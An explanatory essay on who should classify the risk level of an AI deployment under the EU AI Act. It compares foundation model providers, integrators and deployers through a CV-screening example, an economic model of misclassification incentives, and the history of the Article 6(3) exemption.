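# Who should classify the risk level of an AI deployment: the model provider, the integrator or the deployer?

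## What does it mean to classify a deployment's risk, and who could do it?

Classifying the risk of an AI deployment means deciding whether a particular use of an AI system falls into a legal category that carries heavier duties. Any law that regulates AI by risk depends on somebody making that decision. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It has four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, the EU's executive body: banned, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. Whether a system counts as high-risk matters most because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains, most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems.

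A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list spans eight areas and includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The Annex III rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The law assigns high-risk status by category rather than by measured danger, so a hiring tool stays high-risk even if it is carefully tested, and carelessness alone does not make an unlisted product high-risk.

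A general language model has no single use that a legislator could label high-risk. The same model can draft a restaurant's menus and reject job applicants, and only the second use triggers the heavy duties. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design. By their classification, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while a customer-service agent mostly has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. Someone therefore has to examine the use and decide whether it is high-risk.

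### The supply chain and an example

At least three kinds of organisation could classify a deployment's risk. The foundation model provider trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The integrator builds a product on that model. The deployer uses the product under its own authority, in the course of its work.

An applicant-screening assistant, for example, can involve three separate firms linked by contracts. The foundation model provider sells access to a general language model. The integrator, a software company, buys that access and builds the assistant. For each vacancy, the assistant sends the job description and every CV to the model with instructions to score the fit, then ranks the applicants by score. The deployer is an employer that subscribes to the assistant, and its recruiters interview people from the top of the list.

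The applicants are outside the chain, but the ranking determines whether a recruiter reads their application. They have no contract with the software company or the firm that trained the model, they did not choose the assistant, and they may not know it exists.

This assistant is easy to classify under the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for comment in May 2026, classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the draft is the most detailed official account of which systems count as high-risk.

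Small changes to the product can move it across that line. Under the same draft, tools that file the contents of CVs in a searchable database or schedule interviews are not high-risk. A tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a vacancy is outside Annex III altogether, since the applicant runs it and the employer never sees its advice. The European Commission would exempt a system that writes job descriptions using qualifications set by a human recruiter, but would treat it as high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself. All of these tools could run on the same model, so whoever classifies them needs to know what the product does with the model's output, and sometimes what the employer does with the product's output.

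In a variant without the software company, a recruiter opens a plain chatbot, pastes in the same CVs and asks for a ranking. The applicants face much the same treatment, but nobody upstream designed anything for recruitment. The chatbot is what the Act calls a general-purpose AI system, meaning one that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. One firm may supply both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT, or two firms may, as when Microsoft offers Copilot on OpenAI's model. Schnurr (2026) draws that distinction in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, and notes that a firm in Microsoft's position may lack full information about the model in its own product.

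Real chains are often longer than either version. A cloud company may host the model, in which case the software company has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the firm that trained the model. An AI agent may also query an outside search engine. As Schnurr observes, the operator of a service like that may not know that it is contributing to a high-risk system, because the connection is made only when the agent runs. An operator can therefore influence the result without being able to classify its risk.

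### Two meanings of "provider"

In the AI industry, "provider" usually means the company behind the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the legal meaning is wider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under their own name. Both the firm that trained the language model and the software company that sells the screening assistant fit this definition.

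The foundation model provider and the software company provide different things. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent built on a third-party model as two regulatory objects, the model and the system, each with its own obligations. High-risk classification applies to the system. So when the European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that "the provider" is responsible for assessing the intended use, it means the software company in the example. A reader used to the industry's usage would take "the provider" to mean the foundation model provider and assign the responsibility to the wrong company.

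The Act adds a third term, "downstream provider", for a firm that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model is therefore both a model provider and a downstream provider. If an employer commissions its own screening tool and puts it into service under its own name, it is both the Act's provider and the deployer, and there is no separate integrator. It is safest to use "foundation model provider" for the firm that trains the model, "integrator" for the firm that builds on it, and "the Act's provider" for the legal role.

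### Four separate jobs

"The deployer should be responsible for the risk" could mean that the deployer decides whether the use is high-risk, carries out the duties that follow, checks somebody else's decision, or pays if the decision was wrong. People who argue about responsibility along the AI supply chain often switch between these meanings, but a reason to give a party one of these jobs may not be a reason to give it another.

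In the screening example, the software company must classify the risk because it is the provider under the Act. It must do this before the product goes on sale, based on its own account of what the product is for.

The software company's decision can create duties for its supplier and its customer as well as for itself. The company must make the assistant appropriately accurate and robust, and keep managing its risks. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, and send the results to the authorities. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment. A firm that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the company that the Act defines as the provider. Schnurr examines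 this rule at length.

Under the Act, the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises compliance, checks classifications and can overrule them. Private parties can also check. An employer could ask the software company to explain its rating before signing the contract, and a foundation model provider could ask its customers what they are building. Either could question a classification without taking over the job of making it.

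Who bears the loss from a wrong classification is also a separate question. Suppose the software company rates the assistant as low-risk, the employer buys it in good faith, and an authority disagrees a year later. The software company may face a penalty. The employer may have to stop using the tool in the middle of a hiring round, and whether it gets its money back depends on the contract. Applicants the assistant ranked badly in the meantime have already lost their chance at the job. A legislator can make the party that classified, the party that profited or the party with the most money liable. The firms can then shift some of that liability among themselves through contracts that the applicants had no part in negotiating.

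With the plain chatbot, perhaps nobody does the first job. The supplier may never have thought about this employer's vacancy, and the recruiter may see the exercise as a quick way to get through a pile of CVs. Under the Act, either the supplier or the employer could be responsible, depending on how the supplier presented the product and whether the employer changed its purpose. Until someone raises the question, no one carries out the high-risk duties, just as if the use had been rated low risk, and an authority has no decision to review.

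### Two kinds of error

Under-classification means rating a high-risk use as low, as the software company would if it described its assistant's ranking function as a filing aid and skipped the high-risk duties. Over-classification means rating a low-risk use as high, as the company would if it applied the full set of requirements to an interview scheduler. Both are mistakes in applying the legal category. Someone who thinks the category should also include CV advice for applicants disagrees with the legislators who defined it, rather than with the classifier.

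Under-classification mainly harms the applicants. The European Commission gives the example of a ranking tool that places people of one gender, or people with disabilities, low on the list or leaves them off it. It justifies the high-risk status of recruitment tools partly by the imbalance between recruiters and applicants: employers and recruiters know a great deal about the candidate, the job and the labour market, and hiring is the main way into work. Competitors who classified honestly also lose, because they bear compliance costs that the under-classifier avoids.

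Over-classification first burdens the integrator with extra documentation, testing and delay. The employer then pays a higher price or goes without the product. For a small firm, the expense of a high-risk classification can have a similar effect to a ban. Schnurr is also worried about suppliers, who he argues may refuse to supply high-risk products at all if they find the duty to share information vague or excessive. He says the loss would be greatest in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. CERRE's members, who include Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which his paper appears, and large technology firms have an interest in light duties for suppliers. His argument seems plausible as an account of what could happen.

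Over-classification is also easier to notice than under-classification. An employer that pays for needless compliance can see it in the price and complain to the seller. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from the rejection letter whether software was involved, let alone whether the software company classified it correctly. Companies and regulators are therefore likely to hear more complaints about over-classification, even if the two errors are equally common.

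### Two older regimes with the same choice

Legislators have had to choose who makes a classification before. Under Britain's off-payroll working rules, usually known as IR35, someone must decide whether a contractor who sells their work through their own company would count as an employee if the client had hired them directly. The contractor's company used to decide, but the government moved the decision to the client, in 2017 for public bodies and in 2021 for medium-sized and large private firms.

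Know-your-customer rules require a bank to identify its customers and rate the risk that each will launder money. The bank may rely on another firm's checks, but it remains responsible for the result.

These regimes are comparable to the AI Act because the classifier is in a similar position. In all three, a private party with a financial interest in the result applies a legal category to a particular case and depends on someone else for some of the facts. A public authority reviews only part of this work, usually afterwards. The two older regimes also have years of results, whereas the Annex III rules do not yet apply. In those two regimes, the classifiers sit at opposite ends of the supply chain. The client under IR35 uses the service, so it is the nearest equivalent of the deployer. A bank rates the people it supplies, as a foundation model provider would if it had to rate its customers'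 uses of its model.

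## What does each party know, and what does it gain from a low or a high rating?

A company that rates its own AI product as high-risk takes on duties that cost money straight away. It can avoid those costs by giving a low rating, but it may be punished if the use was really high-risk and an authority finds out. Economists treat tax evasion in much the same way, as a choice between a certain cost now and an uncertain one later. A simple version of that comparison helps predict how each party in the chain would classify the product.

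### The threshold model

Suppose the software company that sells the applicant-screening assistant believes with probability *q* that the assistant is high-risk. A high rating costs the company *C*, for documentation, testing and delay. If the company rates the assistant low and is wrong, an authority detects the mistake with probability *p*, and the company then loses *F*, which includes the fine and any lost sales. On average, a low rating therefore costs *q* × *p* × *F*. A company that cares only about money rates the assistant low when that figure is less than *C*, or in other words when *q* is below the threshold

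$$q^* = \frac{C}{pF}$$

The company's choice of rating depends heavily on how often the authority detects wrong low ratings. Suppose *C* is €30,000 and *F* is €1,000,000, figures chosen for illustration and not as estimates. If the authority catches 2% of wrong low ratings, the expected penalty for a use that is certainly high-risk is €20,000. Spending €30,000 to avoid that makes no financial sense, so the company rates the use low even though it knows better. If the authority catches 30%, the expected penalty rises to €300,000 and the threshold falls to 10%. The company then rates as high any use with more than a 10% chance of being high-risk, including many that are not. A company that is certain its use is high-risk switches to a high rating at a detection rate of 3%.

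These results depend heavily on the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats an earlier estimate that bringing some systems into line with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. At that cost, and with *F* still at €1 million, the company would not gain from rating a case as high, even if the case were certain to be high-risk and the detection rate were 30%. The Act's maximum fines are well above €1 million, but nobody knows what a typical fine will be, because the Annex III rules do not apply yet.

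The model leaves out that a company that gets caught may have to do the compliance work anyway. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper about AI agents whose proposals an auditor may check, uses a similar condition in which an agent caught cheating loses its gain and also pays a penalty. With the numbers above, that change would lower the necessary detection rate from 3% to about 2.9%. The omission matters little when the penalty is much larger than the cost of compliance.

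Only the product of *p* and *F* matters in the formula, so a 2% chance of losing €15 million deters as much as a 30% chance of losing €1 million. In practice they differ because a company cannot pay more than it has. A start-up with €200,000 in assets can ignore any part of a fine above that amount. At a 30% detection rate, its expected penalty is at most €60,000, and it gives a low rating to any deployment it thinks is less than 50% likely to be high-risk. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game a classifier, treats detection and penalty as separate instruments for this kind of problem. It finds that a firm and a planner acting for society would choose different mixes of the two.

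The formula predicts what a company will do, but working out what it should do takes a separate calculation. Suppose the high-risk duties would prevent €300,000 of harm to job applicants whenever a use is high-risk. Spending €30,000 on them is then worthwhile if the chance that the use is high-risk exceeds 10%, which is also the company's threshold at a 30% detection rate. At a 2% detection rate, the company faces an expected penalty of €20,000 for a harm fifteen times as large.

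### When one party pays and another is punished

The discussion so far has assumed that the same company bears both *C* and *F*. A party that bears *F* but not *C* has a threshold of zero, so it rates every use high unless it is certain that the use is low-risk. A party that bears *C* but not *F* rates every use low. Banks that defensively report customers to the authorities are close to the first case.

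A foundation model provider would tend to rate too many uses as high-risk if the law made it rate its customers' uses and fined it for mistakes. The customers would do most of the compliance work, and the provider would lose only the business of those who left. Say it earns €5,000 a year from a typical customer and expects one in ten to leave after a high rating. A high rating then has an expected cost to the provider of €500 rather than €30,000. Even at a 2% detection rate, it would give a high rating to any use with more than a 2.5% chance of being high-risk. Hamdani predicts a similar result for internet service providers in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*. He argues that full liability for what users do would lead these providers to censor too much, because their incentives diverge from those of their users.

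The prediction reverses for a customer who is worth €500,000 and would certainly leave if its use were rated high-risk. The provider would lose more from a high rating than from the expected penalty of €300,000 for a low one, so it would choose a low rating even if it was sure that the use was high-risk. Such a provider would be strict with small customers and lenient with large ones, whatever they used the model for.

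A provider that drives a customer away with a high rating can lose more than access fees. Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that the provider often sells them the computing power to do it. But customers may find it hard to leave, because an application built around the quirks of one model can be costly to move to another (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025). In that case, the provider loses little by rating their deployments too high.

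The integrator most resembles the company in the basic model. It pays for compliance and can be fined, but it can spread the cost of one product over all its buyers. If 100 employers subscribe to the assistant, a cost of €30,000 comes to €300 each. However, a rival that rates the same kind of product low can undercut the integrator.

An employer that had to classify the assistant would also pay much of the cost of a high rating through a higher price. If the seller withdrew the product instead, the employer would lose a tool that saves its recruiters time. A wrong low rating would mainly harm applicants, so without a penalty the employer would have little financial reason to choose the high rating.

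Companies can also change the facts that determine the rating. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They give the historical example of a small vehicle that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car under American environmental rules. They expect some AI companies to present an education product as a general-purpose one, and some deployers to adjust a system with written prompts rather than further training, so that they can deny having modified it substantially. Yew and colleagues say there is little documentation so far of such behaviour under the AI Act, and courts may reject some of the arguments it relies on.

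Placing the burden on one party can also change how the others behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose system and a "specialist" that adapts it. In the simplest version, both earn more if the final product is safer, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. With equal revenue shares and costs, for example, each company might contribute 0.5 units of safety, for a total of 1. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure a total of 0.9. The generalist then earns more by contributing nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

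Laufer and colleagues find that the requirement backfires only when it is weak, and that suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off. Their model is about investment in safety rather than classification, but a foundation model provider with no part in classification would have a similar reason to leave all the fact-finding to its customers.

### Who knows enough to classify?

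The three parties would start with different values of *q*. An employer knows whether its recruiters use the assistant to choose whom to interview or only to book interviews, so its *q* is usually close to 0 or 1. A foundation model provider with 1,000 business customers might know only that about 5% of them work in fields listed in Annex III.

For simplicity, assume that those 50 customers are the only ones with a high-risk use. If the provider gives every customer the same rating, it will misclassify 50 customers by rating them all low or 950 by rating them all high. At €30,000 per customer, rating them all high would cause €28.5 million in unnecessary compliance costs.

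Stricter enforcement would not help the provider tell its customers apart. If it had to bear the full €30,000 for each high rating, it would rate everyone low until the detection rate reached 60%, and everyone high above that. It would go from 50 wrong low ratings to 950 wrong high ratings. An employer with the same costs would classify its own use correctly at any detection rate above 3%, provided it knew whether that use was high-risk.

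The provider could classify more accurately by finding out which customers work in listed fields, but a customer's field does not determine the risk level of its deployment. A recruitment agency, for example, may use the model only to schedule interviews. If 25 of the 50 customers have low-risk uses like that, a provider that rates by field over-classifies those 25 and rates the rest correctly.

A party's knowledge also depends on whether it has a reason to look. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance its use is high-risk, and would bear both *C* and *F*. At a 30% detection rate, a low rating carries an expected penalty of €15,000. If the company investigated first, it would pay for compliance only if the use turned out to be high-risk, at an average cost of €1,500. The investigation is therefore worth up to €13,500. At a 2% detection rate, the company would choose a low rating whatever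 it found, so weak enforcement can leave it with no financial reason to investigate.

The deployer's advantage is mostly its knowledge of the facts. A small employer may know exactly how it uses the assistant but never have heard of Annex III, in which case its *q* could be almost anything. It may also misunderstand the product. For example, it might not know whether its tool for writing job descriptions also chooses the qualifications, which would make the tool high-risk.

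The integrator would know what the tool is meant to do, because it designed it. Integrators often add instructions or safety settings that adapt a model to a particular use, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* observes, and they strongly influence how people use it. An integrator knows less about a customer who uses the tool in a way it did not plan for.

The foundation model provider knows the most about the model, including how it was trained and tested. That knowledge is little help in classifying a use, but it matters for the duties that follow, such as making the assistant accurate. It can also go out of date if another company changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, where a company further down the chain could override that training.

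Providers that publish a model for anyone to download can do little to monitor, moderate or prohibit its use, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Even when companies have contracts with each other, information may not reach the one that needs it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how poor communication between organisations lets a flaw in one component, such as a model update, spread to many products.

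### What do older theories recommend?

Legal scholars and economists asked which of several parties should be liable for a harm long before AI supply chains existed. One influential answer is the "cheapest cost avoider". In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) propose that a court should hold liable whichever party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court does not have to make the comparison itself.

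Their proposal was an alternative to the test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under that test, someone is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. The threshold model has the same form, but the company weighs an expected penalty instead of the harm.

Calabresi and Hirschoff illustrate the cost of choosing the wrong party with an accident that would do $100 of damage. The person who would cause it can prevent it for $5, and the victim can prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, victims receive no compensation if they could have prevented the accident for less than the damage. The person who would cause it can therefore skip the $5 precaution and rely on the victim to spend $50. The accident is prevented, but at a cost $45 higher than necessary.

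Applied to classification, the test does not favour the foundation model provider, which would have to question or monitor 1,000 customers to learn something each of them already knows. The choice between integrator and deployer depends on the product. If 200 employers buy an assistant that can only rank applicants, the integrator can classify it once so that each employer doesn't have to repeat the work. With a general-purpose chatbot, the employer may be the only party that knows anyone is using it for recruitment.

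Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach fits imperfectly here. They acknowledge in a note that the party best able to judge is not always the party best able to act, and say that a court must then weigh the parties' comparative advantages. An employer, for example, can easily recognise a high-risk use but still be unable to test or repair the model. Their approach also relies on the chosen party bearing the cost of accidents, which gives it a reason to weigh that cost properly against the cost of prevention. But a company that classifies under the AI Act faces only an uncertain penalty, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

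The case for involving the foundation model provider is stronger if the power to stop a use is what matters. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Lawmakers and courts have applied related forms of liability to accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A foundation model provider that sells access over the internet resembles a gatekeeper because it can cut off a customer, but it loses that power over a model it has published for download.

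But a provider that can refuse service may not know whom to refuse. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists other recognised weaknesses of gatekeeping. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to police, as with the €500,000 customer, and they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Where several gatekeepers work on the same transaction, some checks can be missed. For example, a cloud company and a model provider might each assume that the other has checked the customer.

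The AI Act relies on companies to place themselves under its heavier rules, so giving a system a high rating is similar to reporting oneself to the authorities. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of such reporting. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect the parties that report themselves, and those parties exchange an uncertain sanction for a certain one. That certainty could matter to a small firm that would rather pay €30,000 for sure than face a 2% chance of losing €1 million, even though the expected loss from taking the chance is only €20,000.

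A company that cares only about its average cost will report only if that costs less than staying silent. If the expected penalty for silence is €20,000, a legislator could attract reports by charging companies that come forward €19,000. But the cost of a high rating comes from the duties it brings, so cutting that cost from €30,000 to €19,000 might mean removing some of the safeguards. The comparison also works only for parties that classify their own conduct. A foundation model provider would be reporting on its customers, often without knowing what they had done.

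It would therefore have to ask them, and their answers may not be very informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a well-informed sender whose message influences a decision that affects both sides. This is now known as "cheap talk", because the sender can say anything, true or false, without expense or penalty. They show that the sender divides the possibilities into bands and reports only which band applies, rather than exactly what it knows. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

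In a standard example, a product's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the regulator's decision and the one that side wants. If the seller wants the regulator to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is, the seller can send at most two believable messages, "low" for any risk up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above. If the seller wants the regulator to underestimate the risk by 0.25 or more, its messages convey no information.

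A high official rating under the AI Act costs money and a false low one can lead to a penalty, so these ratings are not pure cheap talk. But Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds that communication comes arbitrarily close to cheap talk as the cost of misreporting shrinks. If enforcement is weak enough, an authority learns very little from a low rating, because companies with high-risk products would choose it too. A high rating is more believable when it comes from the company that has to pay for it.

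The theory fits best when a model provider asks a customer what it plans to do and cannot check the reply. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what it says. The assistant's instructions and marketing are closer to the second case, since an authority can read them. A recruiter's private use of the ranking is much harder to verify.

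### The three parties compared

The entries below describe typical cases, and an individual company may differ, especially if it fills more than one role.

| | Foundation model provider | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the use | Usually weak; it may know a customer's field, and often not even that if it publishes the model for download | Strong for the uses it designed, weaker for unexpected ones | Strong on the facts, often weak on the law |
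| Knowledge of the model | Strong, until someone else modifies it | Partial; it relies on its supplier and its own tests | Usually weak |
| Gain from under-rating | Keeps valuable customers and their spending on computing power | Avoids compliance costs, sells sooner and can undercut rivals | Keeps a cheap and convenient tool and avoids extra duties |
| Gain from over-rating | Protection from penalties while customers pay for most of the compliance | Legal safety and reassurance for cautious buyers, at its own expense | Protection if someone challenges its decision, at the risk of a higher price or losing the tool |
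| Ability to pay a penalty | High for the largest companies, lower for small developers | Ranges from start-ups to large technology companies | Ranges from small employers to banks |

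## Whom does the EU AI Act ask to classify?

The EU AI Act leaves the first decision about risk level to the provider as the Act defines it, which for the applicant-screening assistant is the software company. The company does not need the foundation model provider or the employer to agree, and no authority has to approve its rating before the first sale. The European Commission calls this a self-assessment in its draft guidelines.

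The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines and released a draft on 19 May, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It then took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. No final version had appeared by late November. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks the draft still matters because national authorities are likely to follow it.

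### The company describes its own product

The software company begins with the assistant's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that an AI system's provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The company therefore writes the description on which its own rating depends.

The company has some freedom in how it describes its system. The European Commission expects the description to set out the system's functions, define its scope unambiguously and cover each context the company has in mind. If the manual describes the assistant as a filing aid but the website advertises shortlists of the best candidates to employers, an authority can consider both. A company in doubt can ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or the market surveillance authority.

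A use that goes against the instructions is not part of a product's intended purpose, even if the software company could have predicted it. If one recruiter uses an interview scheduler's booking records to decide whom to reject, the scheduler stays low-risk for the software company. However, an employer that changes a product's purpose can become its provider under the Act.

### Two routes in and one way out

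The company then compares the purpose with the law's two routes to high-risk status. The product-safety route in Article 6(1) could cover a system that stops a lift when something blocks the doors, but not a screening assistant. The other route, in Article 6(2), covers systems listed in Annex III. The list's employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, and it mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates, both of which the assistant does.

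A listed system can still escape. Under Article 6(3), it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The company can claim this exemption if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as copying details from CVs into a database;
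- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III, for example by translating applications.

The software company cannot rely on the last condition, although it is the most tempting one, because its ranking influences the recruiter's decision by largely determining which applications the recruiter reads. The company could argue that the ranking only prepares the decision, but scoring each applicant is an assessment of the individual case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the European Commission's examples of exempt support work include classifying documents and reorganising information, provided that the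 system makes no such assessment.

The argument also fails because the assistant profiles people. A listed system that does so is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their performance at work. Scoring CVs for fit with a job meets that definition. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that the exemption offers only limited relief.

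The exemption matters more for borderline products. A tool that finds every CV containing the words "welding certificate" can reasonably be described as doing preparatory work. If the software company later sorts the results by predicted suitability, the tool starts to evaluate applicants and that description no longer fits. The customer may notice only that the list is in a different order, but the software company knows what determines the order.

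### Paperwork, correction and fines

Under Article 6(4), a company that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system, and must give the document to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires the company to register itself and the system in an EU database, which is largely open to the public. A company that accepts the high-risk label must register too, and must show that its product meets the Act's requirements. For a recruitment tool, the company checks this itself, without an outside assessor.

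A third answer is that the product does not appear in Annex III at all. The company then has nothing to document under Article 6(4) or to register.

Article 80 sets out how an authority corrects a wrong exemption. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the evaluation finds that the system is high-risk, the authority orders the company to comply by a deadline. Article 80 provides for a fine if the company misses the deadline, or if it chose the wrong rating to avoid the high-risk requirements. Barnes & Thornburg say only that misclassification can lead to penalties.

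A company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore has a good argument that it owes no fine. The argument may not always succeed, because Article 99 separately allows fines for breaching the high-risk duties, and a company that misrated its system will usually have breached some of them. No authority or court has yet had to decide how the two articles fit together.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures in each case, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk duties. The €15 million maximum does not apply to the duties to document and register an exemption, and setting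 a penalty for ignoring them is left to national law.

A national authority usually checks the rating. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would review OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT, while a national authority would review the software company's rating of its assistant. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

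### What the employer must do

If the assistant is high-risk, Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it notices a serious incident, it must tell the software company and the authority. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

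None of these duties requires the employer to decide whether the assistant is high-risk. The employer can read the software company's rating and act on it. A public employer must also check the EU database, because it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from it, but it makes this check already knowing that the system is high-risk.

An employer that relies on a mistakenly low risk rating from the seller still has the Article 26 duties, because high-risk status depends on the law rather than on the seller's opinion. The employer would struggle to fulfil them, since the seller may never have written the instructions that the employer is supposed to follow. An authority setting a fine must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, which ought to protect an employer that had no reason to doubt the rating.

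Rating the assistant too low also makes the mistake harder to discover. If the employer believes the assistant is low-risk, it will not send applicants the notice that Article 26 requires. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but applicants who don't know about the assistant won't know they have grounds to complain.

### How the exemption entered the law

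The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemption. Every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, and a company could not avoid that classification by arguing that its product was harmless. Companies would still have had to judge whether their product's purpose was on the list, and most would have checked their own compliance, so self-assessment was part of the design from the start.

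In December 2022, the governments of the member states, meeting in the Council, proposed an exemption for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. They wanted to avoid imposing heavy duties on minor tools used in sensitive fields. Much recruitment software, for example, sorts files and sends reminders.

The European Parliament accepted the aim in June 2023 but wanted an authority involved earlier. Under its version, a company that thought its listed system posed no significant risk had to send the authority a reasoned notification, and the authority had three months to object. A company that misclassified its system and started selling it before the three months ended could be fined. The final agreement, reached in December 2023, dropped the notification. It replaced the general test of risk with the four conditions and added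 the rule on profiling, the written assessment and the public register.

More than a hundred civil society organisations had called on legislators in September 2023 to restore the original text. They objected that companies would decide whether the law applied to them, that national authorities lacked the resources to check, and that responsible developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. They also expected countries to interpret the exemption differently. The following month, the news outlet Euractiv reported that the Parliament's own lawyers had criticised a draft of the conditions for leaving developers too much discretion and creating legal uncertainty.

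The four conditions and the promised guidelines partly address the complaint about uncertainty. The profiling rule partly addresses the complaint about discretion, and it removes the exemption for many of the products that worry critics most, including CV rankers. A defender of the final text could add that prior review would have delayed harmless products.

Later events support both sides on the question of resources. By 2026 the European Parliament and Council were citing delays in setting up national authorities as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Authorities that did not exist could not have answered notifications within three months or checked anybody's self-assessment. A similar objection has since come up over the Act's separate rules for the most capable models. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 in which signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell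 argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to drop the duty to register exempted systems, while keeping the written assessment, to save companies work. The EU's data protection authorities advised against dropping the duty in January 2026, partly because this would encourage companies to claim the exemption without good reason. In the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council shortened the entries but kept the register, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

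A company no longer has to summarize its reasons for treating the system as exempt or list the countries where it sells the system. It must still state the intended purpose and name the condition it relies on. The summary would probably have taken an hour to write, since the company must document its reasons anyway. Without it, a trade union or a competitor can see that a company claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but not why. An authority can still request the full assessment, and a national equality body can obtain documents through the authority if it needs them for its work.

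The amendment also gives the provider more influence over the product-safety route. A component can qualify as a safety component by fulfilling a safety function, but it now fulfils one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. Software that shortens the queue for a lift is therefore not a safety component merely because it runs inside a lift. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever purpose the provider states.

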